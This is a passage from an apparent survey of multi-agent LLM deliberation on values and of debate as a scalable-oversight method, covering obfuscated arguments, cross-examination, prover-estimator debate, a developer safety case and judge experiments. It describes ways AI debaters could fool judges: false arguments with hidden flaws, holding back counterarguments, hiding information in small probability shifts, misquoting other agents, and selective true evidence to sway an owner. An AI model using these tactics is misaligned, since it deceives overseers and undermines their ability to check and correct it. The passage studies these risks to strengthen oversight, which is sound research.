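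Suppose instead that the processor agent's priorities are such that it would want a rescue if *q* were above 75%. It believes that the shop keeps a second copy of every order, so it puts *q* at 10% and recommends a restart. To the memory agent, this looks like indifference to customers. Then the disk agent reports that the copying stopped at 14:02. The processor agent raises *q* to nearly 100% and supports the rescue, although its priorities have not changed. Pooling the evidence corrected the false belief behind its value judgement.

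An overseer can look for such cases by asking each agent for its estimate of *q* and the value of *q* at which it would change its mind. According to Oxford University Press's summary of Stevenson's essay *The Nature of Ethical Disagreement*, most ethical arguments involve both beliefs and attitudes. The attitudes determine which beliefs are relevant and whether the dispute has ended, and people who agree on all the facts may still be in conflict.

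Philosophers dispute whether either side in such a conflict is mistaken. Stevenson helped develop emotivism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* describes as the theory that people use ethical terms much like exclamations, to express approval or disapproval. Bex-Priestley and Shemmer argue in *A Normative Theory of Disagreement* that if moral judgements resemble desires more than beliefs, as views of this type hold, it is puzzling that people think they disagree at all. Either way, the shop has a practical conflict, because it can't both restart now and wait.

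### How argument could correct a value

Agents that agree on the facts can still give each other reasons. The memory agent might point out that the processor agent kept the shop closed last week to protect customers' refunds, and ask why customers' orders matter less than their refunds. It might mention that the lost orders include a hospital's, which the processor agent had overlooked. Or it might ask whether the processor agent would still put opening hours first if its job were to look after orders instead of keeping the shop running. Each of these challenges appeals to something the processor agent already cares about.

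Language models do give arguably inconsistent answers. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) gives an example about funding public services. One answer praised a decision for ensuring equal access to the internet and educational resources. Another said that giving the money to the busiest library branches could be morally justifiable, but that serving every branch would be more equitable. A second agent could ask which consideration should take priority and why. The first agent could then restore consistency by giving up either answer, so the challenge exposes a problem but doesn't determine how to fix it.

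There is some evidence that models respond to moral reasons. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran groups of three agents, all copies of the same model (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B). They showed an agent either the answer alone from a peer that disagreed with it or the peer's reasoning without the final line, and measured how far each moved the agent towards the peer's answer. On questions about values, the reasoning accounted for 66% to 70% of the two effects combined. However, the reasoning probably still made clear which answer it supported, so some of its effect may have come from the answer.

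An agent can also change its reasons without changing its conclusion. In one of Qian's debates, GPT-5.6 Terra and Inkling both completely disagreed that university matters more for boys than for girls. Terra challenged two of Inkling's arguments, that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted both corrections and kept its answer. When a colleague objected to Qwen3.8-27B's position, the model's rating of its own earlier statement fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases, but it remained almost certain to choose the same option. Members had little to argue about in many of these debates. When they weren't told to be friendly or hostile, 65% to 92% of replies strongly agreed with the message they answered, which may partly explain why so few members changed sides.

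*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) found that discussion changed moral judgements. The study used GPT-4.1 and five open models, including Llama3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B. Each model first rated alone how acceptable it would be to break a moral rule for the greater good. Groups of two or three copies of the model then discussed the question for six rounds and tried to reach a shared judgement. Nobody told any copy to promote a particular view.

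All six models were more accepting of direct harm, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, in groups than alone, though for GPT-4.1 the shift was clear only in groups of three. The published estimate implies that the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as high in a group. When the harm was indirect, such as flipping a switch that would kill one person to save many, the ratings did not change significantly.

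A utilitarian might call this a correction, arguing that discussion had made the agents more impartial. The evidence for that is confusing. Keshmirian and colleagues report that groups were more impartial across all models combined, but their figures for each model, taken at face value, show no significant increase in any and a decrease in three. Five of the six models became more willing to use harm as a means. Llama3.3 groups also became more favourable to some decisions with the worst overall outcomes, which a utilitarian would reject too. Human groups shift in a similar direction, but a study that Keshmirian and colleagues cite traces this to greater attention to consequences.

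### Moving with the group

Copies of one model start with no opposing majority to give in to. When different models disagree, the outcome can depend on which model speaks first. *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates* (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assign blame in 1,000 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models gave their own views and could blame the poster, the other side, both or neither, or ask for more information.

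When two models answered at the same time in each round, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only 0.6% to 3.1% of cases, compared with 28% to 41% for the other two. GPT-4.1 gave way far more often when the models took turns. It agreed at once in nearly 90% of cases when Claude spoke first, whereas Claude agreed at once in about 40% when GPT-4.1 spoke first. The same two models judged the same conflicts, so the quality of the available arguments can't explain this gap. In groups of three, GPT-4.1 steered more than 70% of the verdicts towards "the author is not at fault" when it spoke first and Claude last, but not when Claude spoke second.

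When the models reached agreement, the values they cited also became more alike. In debates that began with a disagreement, the overlap in cited values grew by 30% to 60% if the models ended up agreeing and by 6% to 17% if they didn't. The models may have persuaded each other about what mattered, or they may have adopted a verdict and then cited values to fit it.

A test by Batra and colleagues makes the second explanation more plausible, although it used other models and also covered factual questions. The researchers interrupted agents that were about to change their answers, after the agents had read other agents' messages but before they had written any reasoning. Between 49% and 65% already chose the answer they would go on to give. Among agents that changed their answers without reading any messages, the figure was 13% to 35%. So an agent may change its mind before it writes its reasons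 for doing so.

Newer models do not simply follow the majority. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) had models answer 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. In one experiment, an agent discussed its answer with three copies of the same model whose positions the researchers had assigned. The two weaker models, Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, steadily lost confidence in their initial answers as more copies opposed them. The five more capable models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max, on average held firm when two copies opposed them and one supported them. When all three copies opposed an agent, its confidence in its first answer fell below 50% in 91.5% of cases for the weaker models and 41.5% for the others.

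This independence would also make a misaligned agent harder to correct. In another experiment, Wang and Koch gave eight models arguments for positions at different distances from the models' own. Models closed 30% to 50% of the gap when the position was at most two points away, but only 7% to 24% when it was four or more points away. An agent with extreme values may therefore be the hardest to correct by argument. The effect of distance mostly disappeared on factual questions, though there were only 17 of those.

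Even a group that starts with balanced views can end up with its model's usual opinion. Wan and colleagues assigned opposing positions to agents in 710 contested moral cases from the same type of Reddit forum. After discussion, the majority matched what the underlying model would have said on its own in 66% to 76% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* describes a similar pattern in debates on 20 controversial topics. Conversations between copies of a model settled into regions that depended on the model and not on the topic, while conversations between different models usually ended in between.

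Assigning different values to the agents may not create lasting variety, either. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), the values that simulated characters expressed rarely changed over repeated conversations; the highest rate of change was 6.4%, with Gemma-4-E4B. Yet the group's mix of values differed systematically from the one the researchers intended. An overseer who assigns one agent to defend customers and another to defend opening hours should check that they do so from the start.

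### What counts as correction without an answer key

*Gradual Vigilance and Interval Communication* (2024) reports that a form of debate produced more useful and less harmful answers than single agents did. Such a result depends on someone having decided what counts as harmful. In the shop, the overseer likewise has to choose a standard before it can tell which agent needs correcting.

One way to judge a debate about values is to compare its outcome with human judgement. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes early work that tested whether models could predict people's responses to moral dilemmas. Comparison with human judgement works best where people agree. Wan and colleagues took Reddit cases that had a clear human verdict and that a single model judged correctly when it had all the facts. After agents discussed these cases, the group got 19.2% of them wrong. Wan and colleagues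 attribute the errors to lost facts, although the positions they assigned to the agents may have contributed. Their contested cases had no human consensus, so there was no verdict to match.

Whether AI agents look misaligned also depends on which people they are compared with and how those people's judgements are collected. Models' moral judgements match people's much better in some languages than in others. Human groups also accept harm for the greater good more readily than individuals do, so an AI group that looks misaligned compared with people who answer alone could look well aligned compared with people who have discussed the question first.

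An overseer can test an agent's consistency on new questions because the test requires no human verdicts. But a misaligned agent can be consistent, for example by always putting opening hours above customers' orders. Pressure to be consistent can also mislead an agent about its own views. Wang and Koch told GPT-4o that positions it had not favoured were its previous answers. It adopted them about 90% of the time, compared with 17% when the positions were attributed to another AI. Five other models, most of them newer, adopted supposed previous answers 12% to 42% of the time. A dishonest agent could exploit this by misquoting another agent's earlier answers to it, so the overseer should keep a record of what each agent said.

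The most direct standard for oversight is a written specification of what the overseers want. If the shop's policy is "never discard a paid order to shorten an outage", the processor agent's proposal breaks it. The agents can then argue about what the policy requires, and quoting it can settle the disagreement. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) uses a looser version of this idea. Before two models debate whether an answer is safe, the system selects five relevant aspects of safety that the debaters and the judge must use. This keeps the debate on topic, but a model chooses the aspects for each case, so they may not reflect what any overseer would have written.

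A policy can be vague or wrong. "Protect orders and keep closures short" doesn't tell the agents which goal to put first, and a rule against discarding paid orders could keep the shop closed all day to save a single order. Argument is still useful if it shows the owner a consequence that the policy's author missed, because the owner can then change the policy. If the agents change it among themselves, they may improve it, but they also replace the owner's values with their own.

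Some researchers assess the discussion instead of its conclusion. *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* measures, for example, whether agents respond to one another and whether one dominates. These measures matched human judgements of debates better than consensus did. They can show that an agent gave in even though no one had answered its objection, but a balanced discussion can still leave out a value that none of the agents holds. In *Can LLMs deliberate?*, groups of five agents discussed topics from citizens' assemblies. Their discussions scored almost as high as human ones for quality (2.94 versus 2.98) but much lower for diversity of perspectives (6.5 versus 18.8).

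Agents can also settle a conflict without either changing its values. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) trained two copies of a model with opposing roles to look for solutions that benefited both sides, and another model scored the results. The trained model became much better at resolving conflicts. In the shop, the agents might agree to spend 20 minutes rescuing the largest orders and then restart. That may be a sensible plan, but if the owner would never knowingly give up a paid order, the agents have no authority to agree to it. They should tell the owner how many orders the plan would lose and how much time it would save, and let the owner decide.

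## How debate before a judge is meant to make honesty win

In judged debate, a judge decides between the agents, so they never have to agree. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss. The debaters narrow their disagreement until the last disputed step is simple enough for the judge to check, so the judge doesn't have to understand the whole problem. Whoever is right about that step wins.

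### Narrowing a dispute

Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes are below 16. The answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime. Alice must split her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong. They repeat this until one number is left.

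| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | How Alice splits it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 primes | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 primes | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 primes | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 prime | 14 is not prime, 15 is | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. Her two figures must always add up to the total she is defending, so if the total is false, at least one of them must be false too. If she had said six, she could have given true figures throughout, and Bob would have had no winning reply. Each round halves the range, so a dispute about the primes below a billion takes about 30 rounds to narrow to a single number.

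A debate can be short because it follows one line of argument and ignores the rest. This works only if debaters can't switch arguments. In the earlier holiday example, Alice would lose if she responded to Bob's suggestion of Bali by switching from Alaska to Hawaii, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. A debater also needs to expose only one flaw to win, even if the opponent has made several other points.

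Neither debater has to lie in this game, because both choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Experiments usually assign one debater to the wrong side, but Irving and colleagues hope training will make both honest, because an honest answer is the one an opponent can't beat.

### What perfect debaters could prove

Irving and colleagues describe the power of debate using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Their judge is a program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, the judge can answer questions in the class P. If an agent gives it a solution to check, such as a completed sudoku, it can answer questions in the class NP.

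Debate adds an objection to the solution, a reply to the objection, and so on. Alice can win if she has an opening statement *x*₁ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement that leads the judge *H* to accept her answer:

there is an *x*₁ such that for every *y*₁ there is an *x*₂ … with *H*(question, *x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂, …) = yes

If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play in a debate settles every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is finding perfect play in the board game Go with a limit on the number of turns. A novice can't tell which side is winning a difficult position, but can watch two perfect players finish the game and count the score.

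The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never errs. Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy for debates with human judges. Even when both debaters accept a true premise, people may reject it because it conflicts with what they already believe. Taking a majority vote of several judges, training the judges, or avoiding questions that people judge badly might help.

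The premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie holds in the prime-counting game because Bob can always tell which half contains the false figure. If he couldn't, the method would fail.

### Lies that neither debater can locate

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debates between people on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often make an *obfuscated argument*, a false argument whose flaw neither debater can feasibly find.

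For example, it is possible to prove that a large number isn't prime without finding its factors. For any prime *p* above 2, dividing 2^(*p*−1) by *p* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves 64, so 91 isn't prime, but this calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. Those are easy to find, but no public method can find the factors of RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits, in a feasible time.

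Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She divides her claim into two parts, that it has no factor below some number *X* and that it has none above it. Bob knows that at least one part is false, but he can't tell which. If he could reliably tell, he could keep halving the range until he found a factor. So he has to guess, and after many rounds he will almost certainly be disputing a range that has no factors, and the judge will rule for Alice.

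Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to fool a judge, who could learn that testing for primes is easy and finding factors is hard. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. To build one, a dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. It argues that this claim supports its answer, then repeats the process. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about 1 in 1,000. The debater therefore almost certainly has some false claims supporting its answer, and it doesn't need to know which.

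The honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long honest argument. If a false argument has one flaw in 1,000 steps, a debater that picks a step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing it. Debate needs lies to be easier to refute than to tell, and here they are harder. Barnes and Christiano conclude that an overseer can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters' limited computing power is enough to verify, which is far less than debate was originally hoped to achieve.

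### Cross-examination and arguments written out in full

Barnes and Christiano had more success against ambiguity. Suppose Alice says that the online shop's disk "was working" at 14:02. If Bob shows that it couldn't save orders, she can say she only meant that it could still be read. If he shows that reading is irrelevant, she can go back to the other meaning. Under *cross-examination*, the system saves a copy of Alice when she makes the statement, and Bob can later ask the copy what she meant. The copy hasn't seen the debate since then, so it can't adjust its answer to suit her. Alice has to settle the details of her argument in advance or risk contradicting herself.

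If the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends the theorem from PSPACE to NEXP, which computer scientists believe is a larger class. But cross-examination can't stop obfuscated arguments, because the copy may also be unable to locate the flaw.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) assumes that debaters have limited rather than unlimited computing power. One debater writes out its whole argument in steps that a person could check. The other looks for a wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. Even with limited computing power, the debater with the right answer can expect the larger payoff, because its opponent can no longer hide a flaw in a claim that nobody has spelled out.

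Some steps depend on human judgement, which may vary from one person or occasion to another. One version of the method handles this as follows:

1. Alice states the probability that the next step comes out as "yes", given the earlier steps that it depends on.
2. Separate copies of Alice and Bob each supply a random number. The combined number decides the outcome of the step according to Alice's probability, and neither debater can control it.
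3. Bob either lets the step stand or stops the debate. If he stops it, the judge samples human judgement on that step many times and rules against Alice if her probability is too far off.

If Bob never objects, the last step gives the verdict. The guarantee holds if small errors in the probabilities have only a limited effect on the final answer, with a constant *K* setting the limit. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but the published formula still requires at least 20 million of them to settle one dispute when *K* is 1. That figure comes from a conservative proof, and a practical system would need a weaker guarantee or a model that predicts people's judgements.

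A more basic problem is that an argument that people can check may be far too long to write out, even when the AI's own reasoning is short, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains. To defend a large change to a program, for example, the debater would have to explain how and why every part of the code works.

### Making the accuser find the mistake

*Prover-estimator debate* avoids writing everything out by changing who has to find the error. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability. Alice then has to pick a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. They break that claim down further, and a human judge checks the last one.

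Suppose Alice's conclusion requires ten smaller claims to be true, and one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob rejects the conclusion and gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1, the size of Bob's error, if the claim is true, and loses 0.9 if it is false. Nine of the ten claims are true, so on average she gains nothing. Bob no longer has to find the flaw, because Alice can expect to gain only if she can find a mistake in his estimates.

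If all ten claims are true and Bob gives the same estimates, Alice gains 0.1 whichever claim she picks. But this is a small reward when Bob has wrongly rejected the whole argument, and it shrinks to 0.01 if he does the same again one level down. Bob could therefore defeat many true arguments with little penalty. The method makes later rounds count for more, and it works only for arguments that are *stable*.

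An argument is *ρ*-stable if, for every *ε*, its conclusion has at most a *ρε* chance of changing when each smaller claim has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong. An argument that needs ten claims to be true has a *ρ* of 10. Suppose instead that an argument concludes a drug works if most published studies support it, and two thirds do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, so *ρ* is only 4. To reject this argument, Bob would have to lower his estimates for the supporting studies by about 25 percentage points on average, which gives an honest Alice much more to gain.

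Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about an argument with *d* levels:

- An honest Alice with a stable argument can expect a payoff of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does, if she knows the answer to every smaller claim.
- For any strategy that Alice uses, some strategy for Bob keeps her average payoff close to that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly.

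Bob needs more computing power than Alice, by a factor that includes 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of smaller claims at each level. That term is 512 for three claims but about a billion for ten, so Alice has to break her argument into only a few claims at each level.

If no stable argument exists, the method becomes less useful but not unsafe, since Alice tends to lose even if she is right. A long mathematical proof is a typical case, because one wrong step can ruin it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving such proofs to a program like Lean, which checks every step, and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

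The guarantee has other weaknesses. It holds on average over many questions, so Alice may still get away with a lie on a particular one. Bob's winning strategy also depends on Alice's, so he has to adapt whenever she changes hers. The proof shows that such a strategy exists, but constructs it using the true answers, which nobody has in a real debate. The paper's first version, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem, which the July 2026 version fixes by redefining stability in terms of the probability of each smaller claim taken by itself.

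### Checking robust arguments at random

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler method for the same kinds of argument. Alice again breaks her claim into parts and states an answer to each. Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if he is right, she loses. Otherwise he picks a part at random, and the debate continues with that part.

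Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support it. Bob can then pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one in four chance of catching a false statement, without knowing anything about the papers. If Alice instead says that 50 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn her argument. Bob might have to check all 50 papers to find it, so he can object that the argument is too sensitive to single errors.

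For arguments with other structures, Bob calculates how often to pick each part so that he has at least a 1/*ρ* chance of choosing a false one. Over *d* levels, a lie has at least a 1/*ρ^d* chance of losing. With a *ρ* of 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so 293 debates would expose the lie with 99% probability. Each debate needs at most one human judgement, at the end. If every claim broke into 99 parts over three levels, checking all of them would instead take almost a million judgements.

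This guarantee applies to each question, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. Bob needs to understand only the structure of the argument. But the debaters must agree in advance on how the parts determine the conclusion, Alice must know the answer to each part, and the judge must be right about the last part.

Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that it can only query. Any substantial improvement would therefore have to use some pattern in how people judge, such as a connection between their answers to related questions.

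### Whether training would find the honest strategy

Training may never produce an honest strategy, even when that strategy is the best one. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters that have to learn the judge's standards from verdicts. They construct problems that opposing debaters can never learn to solve, but that two cooperating debaters can learn to solve after a fixed number of mistakes. The result assumes that both cooperating debaters want to find the right answer, so it doesn't make cooperation the safer choice.

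A judge's errors can also lead the debaters to make many more errors of their own. Lechner and colleagues describe problems where the best learner makes at most *d* mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge is wrong *k* times, every learner can be forced to make at least on the order of *d* × *k* mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers apart from *k* errors, it can keep its mistakes close to *k* in the long run. A judge who is wrong in 1% of debates could therefore leave the debaters wrong much more often, however long they train. These problems are specially constructed, so they don't show how often this would happen in practice.

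### When only one debater has the evidence

Lechner and colleagues also expect the main advantage of AI systems over people to come more from facts the systems have learned than from raw computing power. This matters for divided information because, in the theorems, both debaters get the same question and the judge settles the last step.

Suppose the disk agent and the processor agent debate before the shop's owner, and the disk agent lies about when the disk became read-only. If the owner can open the log, one entry settles the dispute. Otherwise, narrowing the dispute doesn't help, because the owner must still rely on the disk agent's word for the final claim.

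It also matters whether the other debater has seen the evidence. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about whether a picture shows a cat or a dog. The judge can't see the picture, but each debater may reveal one pixel. If Alice lies about the colour of a spot, Bob can reveal it and win. If he doesn't, he is in effect admitting that she is right. But if Bob couldn't see the picture either, his failure to challenge Alice would not be evidence that she was right.

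The random checks proposed by Li, Xun and colleagues can partly make up for this, since Bob doesn't need to know which claims are false. Suppose the disk agent says that the disk passed two thirds of its hourly tests, and the owner can look up any test. The processor agent has never seen the results, but it can pick some at random and will soon expose a large exaggeration. It can't do the same if the disk agent says that none of the log's 10,000 entries records a fault, because each random check has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the read-only entry. The rule against sensitive arguments doesn't solve this either, because it would reject the same statement about a healthy disk.

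A processor agent that had read the log could point straight to the entry. Debate therefore needs a rival who knows what is missing and evidence that the liar can't fake, much as disclosure by opposed parties does. Giving the judge a little access to the evidence may not be enough by itself. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, a small 2026 experiment with Llama 3 models, found that a debater told to defend a wrong answer fooled judges who could check up to five facts more often than judges who could check none.

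### What differences in knowledge are worth

Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, derives a formula for how much debate gains from differences in what two models know. Let *K* be the score that the better model's best answer would get alone, judged against the overseer's principles, and let *η* measure the useful knowledge that only the other model can add. The gain from debate is

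Δ = √(*K*² + *η*²) − *K*

If *K* is 0.8, debate adds only 0.006 to the score when *η* is 0.1, but 0.2 when *η* is 0.6. If the two models know the same things, *η* is zero and debate has no advantage over a single model that criticises its own answers. This is a problem for the original plan of training a model in debates against itself, since both debaters would have learned the same things.

Young also shows how a strong incentive to win can prevent debaters from combining what they know. Suppose the disk agent knows when the disk failed and the processor agent knows when the load rose. Each can contribute its fact to a joint explanation or argue for its own side. The explanation is worth 10 points to each agent if both contribute, 6 if both argue, and 3 if only one contributes. An agent also gets a bonus for arguing.

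With a bonus of 3, the first agent to speak would get 10 points for contributing and 9 for arguing, so it contributes, and the other agent does too. With a bonus of 5, arguing would earn it 11 points, so it argues, and so does the other agent, which would have contributed if the first had. The first agent switches to arguing when the bonus exceeds 4, the difference between the explanation's value when both contribute and its value when both argue. Stronger competition can therefore make debate worse when two facts are useful only in combination.

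Agents may also reveal their knowledge slowly. In Young's model, if an agent reveals only a tenth as much useful knowledge per round as it could, full sharing can take about ten times as many rounds, and if it reveals nothing useful, more rounds don't help.

The formula is best read as an upper limit on what debate can add. Young assumes that an ideal debate can draw on everything either debater knows, but doesn't show how a debate would bring that knowledge out. Young also makes the score a linear function that the judge applies perfectly. Such a judge can't be fooled, so the formula leaves out any benefit from a debater exposing a lie.

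Debaters with different knowledge have more to contribute, but they are worse at catching each other's lies than debaters with the same evidence. This explains an apparent conflict with the debate about the picture, which worked because both debaters could see the picture.

### Honest verdicts with other messages

A debater can also win honestly while using the debate for another purpose. Suppose the owner asks only whether the disk failed before the load rose. The disk agent correctly answers yes, but it also aims to get the shop reopened without rescuing the unsaved orders. It can choose true log entries that both prove its point and show how small most of the orders were. The verdict is correct, but the owner comes away thinking that the orders hardly matter.

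*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses this freedom mathematically, using the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice states a probability for each step. The judge has to tolerate small errors in these probabilities, of up to a sixth of a percentage point when *K* is 1. Alice can therefore shift her figures slightly up or down depending on some fact unrelated to the question. Each shift reveals very little about that fact, but the total information revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Doubling the size of the shifts roughly quadruples this information. As long as the shifts remain small, Alice's chance of winning hardly changes.

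Holland and colleagues propose that the other debater also look for errors that lean the same way over many rounds. This catches persistent shifts but gives the judge more work, and it doesn't stop Alice from passing on information in other ways. Their calculation concerns a single hidden yes-or-no fact, and they don't show that a real model would behave like this or that doing so would change anyone's mind. But the calculation does show that a theorem about correct verdicts places few limits on what else an agent can convey. This is a particular concern when agents disagree about values, because an agent can promote its own priorities without saying anything false.

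### What a developer would have to show

The 2025 safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues sets out how debate could support an argument that an AI research agent is safe to use inside the company that developed it. One copy of the agent answers the developers' questions but can't run code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, and sends back a report before the developers reset the system. The developer would have to defend four claims:

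1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong or dishonest answers in only a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps that share small.
4. Mistakes at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

The first claim fails if the agent deliberately avoids strategies that training would reward, for example by never using a counterargument it doesn't want people to learn about. Buhl and colleagues suggest partially testing for this by freezing Alice and continuing to train Bob against her. If her rewards hardly fall, she probably wasn't holding back. They expect a reliable answer to also require methods for examining the model's internals.

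The second claim needs people to judge the final steps well enough and a form of debate that defeats obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues relied on prover-estimator debate, which was still unpublished. Its corrected theorem supports their argument only where the agent can find stable arguments, and nobody knows how many research questions allow this. Lechner and colleagues' results also suggest that the judge's error rate may have to be lower than the one the developer is aiming for.

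Because of the fourth claim, the sketch covers only work where a few errors do little damage. If 1% of 1,000 research answers are wrong, the developer has ten bad results, which may be tolerable if no small group of them can cause a disaster. The copy that answers questions can affect the world only through persuasion, but Holland and colleagues' analysis suggests that honest verdicts do little to limit persuasion. The argument also wouldn't apply to the online shop, where a single wrong answer could lead the owner to restart the machine and lose every unsaved order.

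## What experiments on judged debate have found

The theorems describe debaters that argue almost perfectly before a judge who seldom errs, but experiments have to use existing models and judges. Most experiments measure whether a judge decides better after reading a debate. A few train models on the judge's verdicts to test whether debate serves its original purpose of improving the models themselves.

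Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single agent argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They typically make the consultant defend the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would be right 50% of the time. That makes consultancy fairly easy for debate to beat, while a judge who answers alone is harder to beat.

### Stories that the judge has not read

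In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated questions about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. Most participants belonged to New York University's debate team. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. Both had the whole story and could show the judge short passages, which the software marked as genuine.

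Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, so better debaters might have led judges to the right answer more often. When GPT-4 did the arguing instead, debate and consultancy worked equally well.

Stronger AI debaters soon changed that result. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4-Turbo on the same kind of question, again assigning one debater the wrong answer. The table shows how often the judges were right.

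| Judge | Alone | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers used the one that a model rated most persuasive. More persuasive debaters, who faced equally persuasive opponents, made AI judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants, who argued unopposed, made them less accurate.

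Both studies had a knowledge gap, but the two debaters had read the same story, so information was not divided between them. If one left out a telling passage, the other could quote it.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate also helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. They used nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models as judges, most of them weaker. Debate beat consultancy on every type of question, but it clearly beat a judge answering alone only on reading questions where the judge couldn't see the article. On those questions, judges did even better when they could read the article themselves.

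On questions about mathematics, logic and general knowledge, the judges and debaters saw the same question, and the debaters' only advantage was greater ability. Debate helped the judges of middling strength a little or not at all. It reduced the accuracy of the weakest judge and of the judge that was the same model as the debaters. Debate's early success may therefore have come more from debaters finding evidence for the judge than from their refuting each other.

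Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where a model defended the answer it would have given anyway, which is closer to how a mistaken agent behaves. A consultant convinced the judge about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at rejecting wrong answers, but somewhat worse at accepting right ones.

### A critic for a judge who can see everything

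In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one copy of a model solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argues for its solution. A second copy, the critic, agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. Neither copy has to defend an answer it assesses as wrong. The misaligned views are ordinary mistakes, and information is not divided, because the judge sees the problem and the full solution. The debaters' only advantage is that they can work more out from the same material.

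The table shows how much debate improved the judge's *macro-F1* compared with consultancy. This score averages how well the judge handles correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge itself worked through the problem.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain, in points | Judge checked (consultancy) | Judge checked (debate) |
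|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairs, the main benefit was that judges approved fewer wrong solutions. The critic gave the judges something specific to check, such as an input on which the program would fail. The size of the gain depended partly on the prompt, and with a simpler one the third pair gained only 7.3 points.

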